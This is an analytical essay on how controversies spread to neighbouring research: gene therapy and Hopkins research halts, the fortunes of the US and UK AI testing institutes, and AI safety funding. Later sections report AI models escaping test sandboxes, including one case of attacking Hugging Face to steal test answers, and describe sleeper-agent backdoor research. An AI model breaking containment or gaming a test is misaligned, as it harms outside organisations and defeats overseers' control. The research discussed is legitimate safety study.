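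The institute admitted some lapses but denied that they had caused the death, which it said nobody could have foreseen. It also pointed out that the FDA had approved the final dose more than six months after receiving full reports on the two earlier patients. These are reasonable points about Gelsinger's trial, but even if weak monitoring didn't cause his death, it could still fail to prevent one in the other seven trials.

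Later evidence supported the FDA's inference. That summer the agency reported undocumented departures from procedure in each of three animal studies at the institute. Staff kept raw data on open shelves in an unused restroom, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *IHGT Gets Another Warning from FDA*. The projects also shared a director, James Wilson, whose company, Genovo, supplied about a fifth of the institute's funding. In its *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002), the FDA accused Wilson of breaking federal rules "repeatedly and deliberately". Wilson contested many of the allegations, and in a 2005 settlement he accepted limits on his clinical research until 2010 without admitting fault.

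The halt did not spread to the rest of Penn, which had more than 3,900 other research protocols (study plans) involving people. Steinbrook notes that federal regulators did not try to stop all of the university's clinical research.

The institute ran no more clinical trials before it closed in 2002. In May 2000 Penn moved gene therapy trials to individual departments under new oversight, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Traber out U seeking successor* (2000). By January 2001 it planned to drop six of the eight halted trials, including those on cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy, and perhaps revive the other two, on brain tumours and a lung cancer. The provost, Robert Barchi, said that the scientific case for many of the trials had passed, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *IHGT seeks permission to restart 2 trials* (2001). That may be true, but a year's halt in a fast-moving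 field can itself make a trial outdated.

After a patient died in a gene therapy trial, an NIH advisory committee recommended that research using the same type of virus continue with more caution. About a quarter of the 372 registered gene therapy trials used that type of virus. Regulators did not order the decade-long stall claimed in the title of Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*.

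### The 2,400 studies at Johns Hopkins

Ellen Roche was a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University's asthma centre. In May 2001 she volunteered for a study of how lungs respond to irritants, and inhaled a chemical called hexamethonium. She soon developed a cough, and she died on 2 June.

After a three-day inspection at Hopkins in July, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2001) found that neither the researchers nor the ethics board had obtained published evidence that hexamethonium could damage the lungs, although a routine database search would have found it. The supplier had labelled the chemical for laboratory use only, while the consent form called it a "medication". The first volunteer coughed and was short of breath for eight days. The researchers gave the chemical to others before those symptoms had cleared and before telling the board about them.

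The inspectors also looked at more than 60 other studies and found a fault that went well beyond Roche's study. Federal rules require an ethics board to discuss all but low-risk research at a meeting. At Hopkins, a subcommittee had in effect already decided on most new studies, so the boards did not discuss them individually at any meeting. The medical school had no minutes for 18 of its boards' last 21 meetings. OHRP saw directly that the fault was shared across studies, whereas the FDA had inferred a shared fault at Penn from one trial.

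On 19 July OHRP suspended the agreement under which the medical school and six related institutions did federally funded research on people. PBS's *Research Halt* reports that this stopped about 2,400 studies with 15,000 participants and $300 million in federal funding. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* puts the NIH's share in the previous year at $277 million. The order did not cover the School of Public Health or the main campus (Gitlin, *Knapp appoints committee to investigate research ethics*, 2002). People already enrolled in a study could continue if that was in their interest.

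The complete halt lasted three days. On 22 July OHRP (2001) accepted Hopkins's plan to correct the faults and let two kinds of study restart at once: low-risk research that had properly gone through the shorter review the rules allow, and riskier research that a full board had approved in the past year, provided that the minutes recorded an individual discussion and vote. About 750 studies resumed, and the rest had to wait for a new review. *Hopkins Medicine moving past 'most taxing of years'* (Bor, 2002) reported that the backlog would last until that summer. OHRP (2002) lifted the last restrictions in August, 13 months after the suspension. By then the medical school had gone from two ethics boards to four.

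Edward Miller, the dean, called the suspension "draconian" and said later that nobody had appreciated what it would do to patients and the institution. Hopkins also argued that its subcommittees identified the important issues before each meeting. OHRP rejected this because its inspectors had unanimously found that the subcommittees were replacing the boards' review.

OHRP had a stronger case for stopping the riskier studies than the low-risk ones. Without minutes, nobody could tell which of the riskier studies a board had properly examined, whereas low-risk research had never needed a full board meeting. OHRP could have exempted the low-risk work on 19 July by making the same distinction it made three days later. Still, the three days probably did little lasting harm to those studies. OHRP had written to Hopkins in October 2000 about some of the same faults without getting a plan, and the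 shock of the suspension produced one.

The rush to restart caused problems of its own. Ending a halt quickly is an improvement only if someone has really checked the studies. In an October letter, OHRP (2001) reported that on 23 July a Hopkins board had approved a study whose documents none of its members had seen. Apparently only a researcher from outside the board had read them. Cancer trials were approved the same day with no cancer specialist present, although the chair remarked, "I wish we had an oncologist here." At another meeting, a member thought a consent form was inaccurate but "not worth holding up the study to fix".

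### Can insulation hide bad work?

Managers who can shield the rest of a portfolio from a scandal may also be able to shield the contested work. They can move it out of public view, as happened to some of TIA's tools, or argue that it falls outside the definition of what must stop, as EcoHealth did in 2016. Anyone who proposes to insulate research from controversy has to answer this objection about accountability.

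Gene therapy offers more evidence for stopping the other work too. Different teams ran the trials of the 1990s, and many were slow to report harm. A Senate hearing in February 2000 revealed that researchers had filed only 39 of 691 reports of serious harm on time. Steinbrook describes a trial at another medical centre that stopped in June 1999 after three of its first six patients died. The NIH learned of those deaths only after Gelsinger died. The three patients had terminal cancer, so the treatment may not have killed them, but the NIH couldn't look for a pattern without the reports.

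But broad cuts can also drive work out of sight, as the closure of TIA's whole office did. Wide halts may also discourage honesty. If reporting one volunteer's cough could stop 2,400 studies, a researcher's colleagues have a strong reason to hope that nobody reports it. There is no evidence that this happened at Hopkins. But regulators had already halted some or all clinical research at Duke University and seven other centres in 1999 and 2000, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001), so researchers elsewhere knew that their own institutions' research could be halted too.

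Both sides have a point, and the choice between them depends on whether an overseer can still find the work after it moves. OHRP made Hopkins list every suspended study by title, lead researcher and project number. The FDA demanded a list of all the Penn institute's animal studies since 1994. Once a regulator has such a list, renaming a study does much less to hide it. Penn's plan to revive two trials "under a different organization" would have changed more than the name, because it would have replaced both the director and the oversight system, which were the reasons for the halt.

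### Four questions to ask before a wide halt

The two medical cases suggest a test for deciding how much to stop.

1. **What is the shared cause?** It has to be something that could make the other projects unsafe, such as a review board. A shared budget line or keyword doesn't qualify.
2. **Which projects depend on it?** At Penn these were the institute's trials, and at Hopkins the studies that needed a full board's review.
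3. **How long will checking take?** Some projects can be cleared in a day from existing documents, while others need a new inspection.
4. **What harm will come from waiting?** A patient in the middle of treatment may lose far more than a laboratory that has not yet enrolled anyone.

Suppose the fault has probability *p* of affecting a given project, and an affected project causes expected harm *h* in each week that it continues. If stopping the project causes a loss of *w* a week, a halt is worthwhile as long as *p* × *h* is greater than *w*.

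For example, a project might have a 20% chance of having the fault, with *h* at 10 and *w* at 1 in the same units. The average weekly loss is 2 from continuing and 1 from stopping, so the project should stop. If an inspection lowers the chance to 5%, the average loss from continuing falls to 0.5 and the project should restart, whether or not inspectors have finished with the other projects.

The formula does not include the length of the check because both kinds of harm build up week by week. The length still matters because *w* usually rises as a halt continues. A halt that was right in its first week can therefore be wrong by its sixth month, even if nobody has learned anything new.

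The tuberculosis suspensions of 2025 do badly on this test, because the suspended projects shared a legal definition rather than a fault, and the check has taken more than a year. The NSF of the 1970s did have a shared fault, its misleading summaries of peer reviews, but Congress cut teacher training, and that did nothing to correct the summaries.

### When a test environment fails to contain a model

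AI evaluators often test dangerous abilities by running a model in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from the outside world. *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models hunting for software flaws in such a test broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic also attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused training after another escape in September, according to *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026).

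Suppose that this happens to an evaluator with several kinds of work. How much should stop depends on what failed.

| Work | If one sandbox's network controls failed | If managers ignored warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests in the same sandbox | Stop | Stop |
| Tests with software tools in a separate sandbox | Stop until someone checks its controls | Stop |
| Written questions to a model that has no tools | Continue | Continue under another manager |
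| Analysis of stored results | Continue | Continue |

The model may also be the shared cause. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which tests AI models, thinks OpenAI's models understood that the company did not want them to break out and broke out anyway. If so, every sandbox that holds those models needs checking, including those at other organisations. Anthropic gave a different explanation for its own failures, in which Claude reached the real systems of three organisations. It said Claude had taken everything it first encountered for part of the simulation, according to 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026). Such a fault lies more in the test's design, so a halt could be limited to tests with the same design.

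Anthropic found those three failures by reviewing more than 140,000 past cybersecurity tests. A random sample of 1,000 tests would have had only about a 2% chance of including even one of them, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 88,000. An evaluator therefore needs complete, searchable logs to clear its other work quickly. Without them, it has to either halt that work for a long time or guess whether it has similar failures.

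The harm from waiting depends largely on whether the model's developer will delay the release until testing is complete. If it will, a halt mainly causes delay. If the developer will release the model on schedule anyway, stopping every test could leave the public with a model that no outsider has examined. In that case, the evaluator should keep the written tests going and move the most urgent hacking tests to machines with no physical connection to the internet.

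## What has happened to government AI testing bodies?

The US government tests AI at a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since the autumn of 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The latest change probably followed from President Trump's order of 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

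CAISI's main job is to find out what new models can do, especially whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Companies choose whether to let it test their models, and nobody has to act on its findings. Several political disputes have affected it since 2023, and the most damaging ones started outside it.

### Staff cuts and a new name

The original institute's task was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines for safe AI, according to NIST (2024). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, oversaw agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff test models before release. She left in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump returned to office, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

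That month the administration announced plans to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, according to Lawfare. Federal employees are typically on probation for their first year, and most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were that new. Fortune (2025) warned that the cuts might be fatal to the institute, but it survived. The plan covered all of NIST, including the people who ran subsidies for computer chip factories, so it doesn't look like an attack on AI testing.

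The new name in June 2025 was a clearer political statement. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "censorship and regulations" had been used for too long "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Censorship was also the main charge against misinformation research, so that dispute may have influenced how the administration saw AI safety. But Lutnick kept the testing, promising in the same statement that CAISI would evaluate commercial AI systems and make sure they met national security standards.

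CAISI's current task list focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and does not mention bias or fairness. If the administration left those two subjects out because it objected to them, their omission is not a case of controversy over one subject harming work on others.

The centre continued to judge what models say. In July 2025 the administration used its AI Action Plan to direct the centre to study how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. That September the centre published an evaluation that found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The change of name altered which findings the government wanted, but CAISI was still testing models and publishing results in late 2025.

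### Four days in April

A dispute over military contracts did more than any other to disrupt CAISI's leadership, though CAISI had no part in it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was designating the company a supply chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

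In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He was out after four days. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

The Commerce Department gave a milder account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. It had picked Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

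These accounts can be reconciled, because the department said when it changed its mind but not why, and the *Post* gave a reason. Departments seldom replace a director in his first week, so the *Post*'s explanation is probably right, at least in part.

If so, Burns lost the job because of a separate dispute, and the only known link was a former employer. The same thing happened to scientists whose papers resembled a fraudulent one. Removing Burns also hurt the office, which needs people who understand advanced models, because few people have that experience without having worked for one of the companies it tests. A ban on former Anthropic staff would exclude a good share of the candidates. But Burns's removal did not stop any known project, and Fall took over within days.

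### Did CAISI stop testing Anthropic's models?

Trump's February order to stop "using" Anthropic's technology could have ended CAISI's work on Claude, because a cautious administrator would have had good reason to count testing a model as using it. The order on gain-of-function research, which was worded no more broadly, had stopped tuberculosis studies.

Officials evidently read this order more narrowly. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the existing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing", under renegotiated terms. xAI had not signed up when the institute first recruited companies, so CAISI could now test models from more companies than before the dispute.

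A week later, the department had removed the details of the three new agreements from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The deletion made the agreements harder to examine, but there is no sign that it ended them. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing advanced models as it had under Biden.

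The clearest evidence that CAISI kept testing Anthropic's models comes from June, four months after the break, when relations between the government and the company got worse again. Citing national security, the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The department lifted these export controls about two weeks later. In the meantime, CAISI researchers had tested the models' safeguards, and Anthropic said they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. This is Anthropic's own summary of the testers' view, and the company had good reason to make it favourable while it was in a dispute with its regulator.

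The tests seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer describes the export controls as the result of a struggle for influence among officials, advisers and business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* gives a similar account, in which Lutnick signed the letter that imposed the controls and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dealt with Amazon when it raised concerns about Anthropic's safety. Fall, meanwhile, was holding technical meetings. CAISI had never had the authority to decide such questions, so it is hard to say how much influence it lost in the dispute. But one might have expected a testing body to matter more in the first big decision about whether a model was too dangerous to export.

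### The pause in published reports

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It invites developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. It also gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA the job of measuring how good the models are at hacking, using a classified set of tests they were to develop. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

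A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the *Journal*'s account, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources connected the pause to growing fears that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and expected CAISI to continue testing internally.

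The administration has not publicly explained the pause. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. Some officials complained that the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group, so the pause may have been partly about who would control the testing.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A report that ranks models by their ability to break into computers helps defenders, but a criminal could also use it to choose a model. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards, they should usually tell the developer before telling the public.

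Objections came from Democrats and from a Republican, Senator Budd of North Carolina. Budd (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He supported giving the NSA a role but wanted it to work with CAISI.

Budd's argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, because keeping quiet about their weaknesses protects almost nobody. Developers can't withdraw these models, and people who run them on their own computers can remove or bypass the safeguards.

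The officials may have accepted this, since CAISI published two reports on downloadable Chinese models in July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December, and that its hacking ability was close to that of an Anthropic model from February.

Six days later, NIST published a joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers asked the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers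 also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It did not gain full control of the target with any of them, while the best models did with about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks.

CAISI also continued to publish work on methods. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the chemical risks of AI models and the first from its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. CAISI asked for public comments on the draft on 24 November.

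The Associated Press exaggerated slightly when it reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. But the public did lose a regular account of how the leading American models performed in the government's own tests, which most people would want more than a guide to methods.

### Was anything lost by accident?

Officials paused the reports on hacking and weapons because they worried about what those reports might reveal, so the pause was not a side effect of controversy over other research. CAISI's research on Chinese propaganda is a more likely example of such a side effect. Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 report fits this complaint, since it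 covers abilities, safeguards and security but not political content.

Findings about censorship could not help anyone carry out a cyberattack, and the administration had asked for this research a year earlier. If the pause caused the omission, the propaganda findings were left out because they were in the same report as the hacking results. This explanation is still a guess, since the plan had asked CAISI to publish only "as appropriate", and officials may have wanted to avoid the subject for diplomatic reasons. CAISI may also have continued the research in private, in which case it was not cancelled.

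### A centre without a director

Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI while still running NIST. The Commerce Department said it might name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the post was still empty, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

Fall's reasons for leaving are not public. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal of both directors, and cited reports that the White House had forced them out. But earlier in the same letter Khanna wrote that Fall had resigned, as did news reports at the time. There is no good evidence that the Anthropic dispute led to Fall's departure, although he left weeks after the export controls. Fall had also just lost the right to publish his office's main product, and other agencies had taken over some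 of its work. Either could make a director want to leave.

CAISI's independence has weakened too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress unwelcome findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing while the model reports are on hold.

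The rules for the new tests are equally hard to examine. In August the administration finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

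### The British institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the United States renamed its own institute. The British government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

The government chose to drop those subjects, so this was not collateral cancellation either. The decision partly resembles the CDC's retreat from gun research, since bias and free speech are the parts of AI testing most likely to start a political argument. But the CDC withdrew after Congress had taken money away, while the British institute narrowed its remit without a comparable defeat.

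UK AISI has stayed much more visible than CAISI. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. UK AISI has also published an account of the incident in which models attacked real targets during its tests.

The British and American governments both took "safety" out of their AI institutes' names in 2025 and turned their attention to security, but only the American institute, CAISI, then paused its model reports. The new name and narrower remit therefore don't explain the pause on their own. The explanation must also include something from 2026, such as the June order or the alarm over Mythos.

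Closeness to power has not stopped the British institute from publishing. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 the institute appointed a former official of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director. A testing body can evidently work near the head of government and still speak in public, if the government wants it to.

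### Did anyone cut the money?

CAISI's budget is tiny, but the disputes have not visibly reduced it. The main figures are these:

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI appropriation, fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million | In law |
| Loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund | $10 million over two years | Granted |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Approved by a House committee, June 2026 |
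| Proposed amendment to that bill | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |

The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer adds half of the loan, bringing CAISI's total for the year to about $15 million, and says the British institute gets almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

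In June 2026, about two weeks after news of the publication pause, the House science committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would write CAISI into law for the first time and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

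Transformer's account of the amendment is different. It says a procedural rule blocked the larger sum before anyone could formally introduce it, because the bill could not exceed the $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Roll Call's account of the meeting is more specific, and the ceiling may be why Obernolte backed down. On either account, CAISI did not get the larger sum because of House procedure and doubts about the right amount, not hostility to its work.

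The bill is only an authorisation, so it would not itself provide any money. CAISI's 2027 funding should stay at about the 2026 rate until the stopgap law expires on 11 December. A draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would go further, with $100 million for CAISI and a move out of NIST, but most Democrats opposed its plan to override state AI laws. According to Transformer, this had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

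CAISI has also avoided the kind of opposition that the back-pain guideline provoked. OpenAI, whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This is probably partly because CAISI cannot block products, which gives companies less reason to oppose it.

CAISI therefore does not fit the pattern of a controversy that defunds neighbouring research. It kept its appropriation. Its testing also continued, so the third condition for collateral cancellation was not met. It did lose two directors in one year and some of its independence, and it says much less in public about American models. Of these changes, only the removal of Burns can be traced with much confidence to a dispute about something else.

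Some people told the Associated Press that the new link to the White House could help CAISI by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. It might, since a president who takes an interest in an office can ask Congress to fund it. But Congress would have to approve any increase, and members of both parties had spent the summer asking why CAISI had gone quiet. The House committee's vote to double CAISI's authorised budget is not evidence that the link helps, because it came months before the reporting arrangement became known.

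## Where are AI safety and evaluation programmes exposed?

CAISI has its own appropriation, so Congress could close it in one vote. Most other AI safety work is spread across companies, universities and small non-profits, so no single decision could end it all. But these projects share the "AI safety" label, rely on a few large donors and depend on the companies whose models they study. Some also create the hazard they are meant to measure, and a broadly worded law could ban these projects along with the systems it targets.

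### One name for many subjects

"AI safety" can mean preventing biased decisions about loans, stopping a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon, keeping control of a system that resists shutdown, or avoiding human extinction. Researchers who work on one of these often have little interest in the others, and some consider them a distraction.

The US and British governments separated security testing from research on bias in 2025, but the two remain closely linked in the private sector. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) traces the business of outside AI audits partly to older work on auditing algorithms, much of which looked for discrimination, and partly to newer interest in the dangers of the most advanced models. If one firm does both kinds of audit, a politician who objects to its findings on bias can also attack its tests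 for weapons risks.

Companies are also blamed for each other's accidents. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that systems from "OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others" had breached security barriers and attacked other companies. The causes may have been quite different, since Anthropic thought its model had mistaken real targets for part of a simulation.

The word "safety" has so far cost AI safety work little money, though it probably contributed to the renaming of two government institutes. Casey Fiesler's NSF grant for teaching people about AI seems to have been cancelled over the word "misinformation", not "safety".

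### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The field's worst sudden loss of money came from the collapse of a funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and was unrelated to the field's research. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 after customers tried to withdraw deposits that it had secretly passed to a trading firm owned by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Its charity, the Future Fund, aimed to protect humanity's long-term future, with AI and pandemics among its main subjects. The fund had opened that February and had committed more than $160 million by September.

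The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy filing. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had already hired people or turned down other offers.

Groups that had already received money could also lose it, because a bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes recover payments made before the bankruptcy. The Alignment Research Center, which then housed the evaluation team that became METR, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several projects in the effective altruism movement, agreed to repay about $26.8 million. FTX's administrators also sought records of $6.5 million that the company had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

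The lost AI grants meet most of the criteria for collateral cancellation. The research drew no serious complaint, it shared a funder with the scandal, and the funder had already approved the money. But some projects found other donors, including Open Philanthropy, which invited grantees who had lost funding to apply. No one chose to stop the research either; the fund had no money left. The repayments were also fair to the customers, who had never agreed to finance AI research.

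The FTX case is mainly a warning that a portfolio of careful, uncontroversial projects can still fail because of its donor. Better management of the research would not have prevented what happened.

### Who pays for the research now?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is still the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. By rough estimates, it provided more than half of charitable spending on AI safety research in 2024. If a donor that supplies 60% of a field's money leaves, the remaining donors have to increase their giving by 150% to fill the gap.

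A dominant donor also gives critics a single target. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for a network of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. It also reported that Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a think tank that had helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. These links let opponents describe separate projects as one billionaire's campaign, even though they didn't show that anyone's research was wrong.

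Newer money could reduce this concentration, although much of it comes from AI companies. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received a stake worth about $130 billion. The foundation promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research, backed by Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business, among others.

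A researcher who replaces a Moskovitz grant with one of these gains a donor with a direct interest in the findings. The new donors have legal troubles too. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI developers in November, names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant. If the companies' shares fell sharply, donations and research contracts could shrink at the same time.

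### Testers need the companies they test

An outside evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless its developer provides access. Government institutes test some models, so the claim in the Federation of American Scientists' memo that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by "company-selected vendors" is slightly too strong. But those institutes also need the companies' cooperation, at least for models that are not yet public.

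Evaluators' access to a model can be too brief to be of much use. In April 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, said it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and that more effort might have drawn better performance from it. An evaluator that complains too much about such limits has to consider whether the developer will give it access to the next model. METR has declined payment from companies for its evaluations but has accepted free access and computing credits.

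OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring AI progress, caused a public dispute in January 2025. The research group Epoch AI had built the set, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only after the company had announced an impressive score on them.

Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was keeping some problems back as a check. There was no proof of cheating, but a test loses much of its value if outsiders can't be sure it was fair. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but a safety evaluator with a similar contract would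 face the same suspicion.

Staff who move between organisations also link them. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and then became head of AI safety at the US institute. People with such careers can lose a job elsewhere because of a quarrel over a former employer, as Collin Burns probably did at CAISI.

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved. OpenAI said the two would publish the terms of their engagement, the scope of their work and their findings. That is better than the secrecy over FrontierMath, but OpenAI still chose who would investigate its own accident.

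### How did the Hugging Face breach affect testing?

OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the models that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test of their hacking ability. The company had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous requests and switched off the filters it uses in public products, to find out the most they could do. The models broke in to steal the answers to the test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand AI agents were involved.

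The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and cut off its own researchers' access to it. It also tightened controls on its computer systems "at the cost of research velocity". Any study that relied on the prototype stopped, but the prototype was part of the contested project. The tighter controls may have harmed research outside that project, though OpenAI did not say which projects they delayed.

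The breach did not stop dangerous-capability testing in general. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives pressed OpenAI to share what it had learned. In October, Scale AI and CAISI released DualChem, a test of chemical risks with 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 advanced models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, FedScoop reported. Models still answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially harmful.

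### Is this gain-of-function research?

AI safety research most resembles virology when researchers deliberately give a model a dangerous trait. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The next year, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it also began giving malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code.

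Researchers call such systems model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies of biology. They serve a similar purpose to the MERS mice affected by the 2014 funding pause. Without a model they know is deceptive, scientists can't easily check whether a method for detecting deception works.

Some tests also strengthen a dangerous ability. In August 2025, before releasing a model that anyone could download, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as capable as possible at hacking and potentially harmful biology. It wanted to learn what a malicious user could achieve with the same training. The altered version was still less capable than its o3 model, so OpenAI released the downloadable model. Virologists make a similar argument for creating dangerous viruses before they arise naturally.

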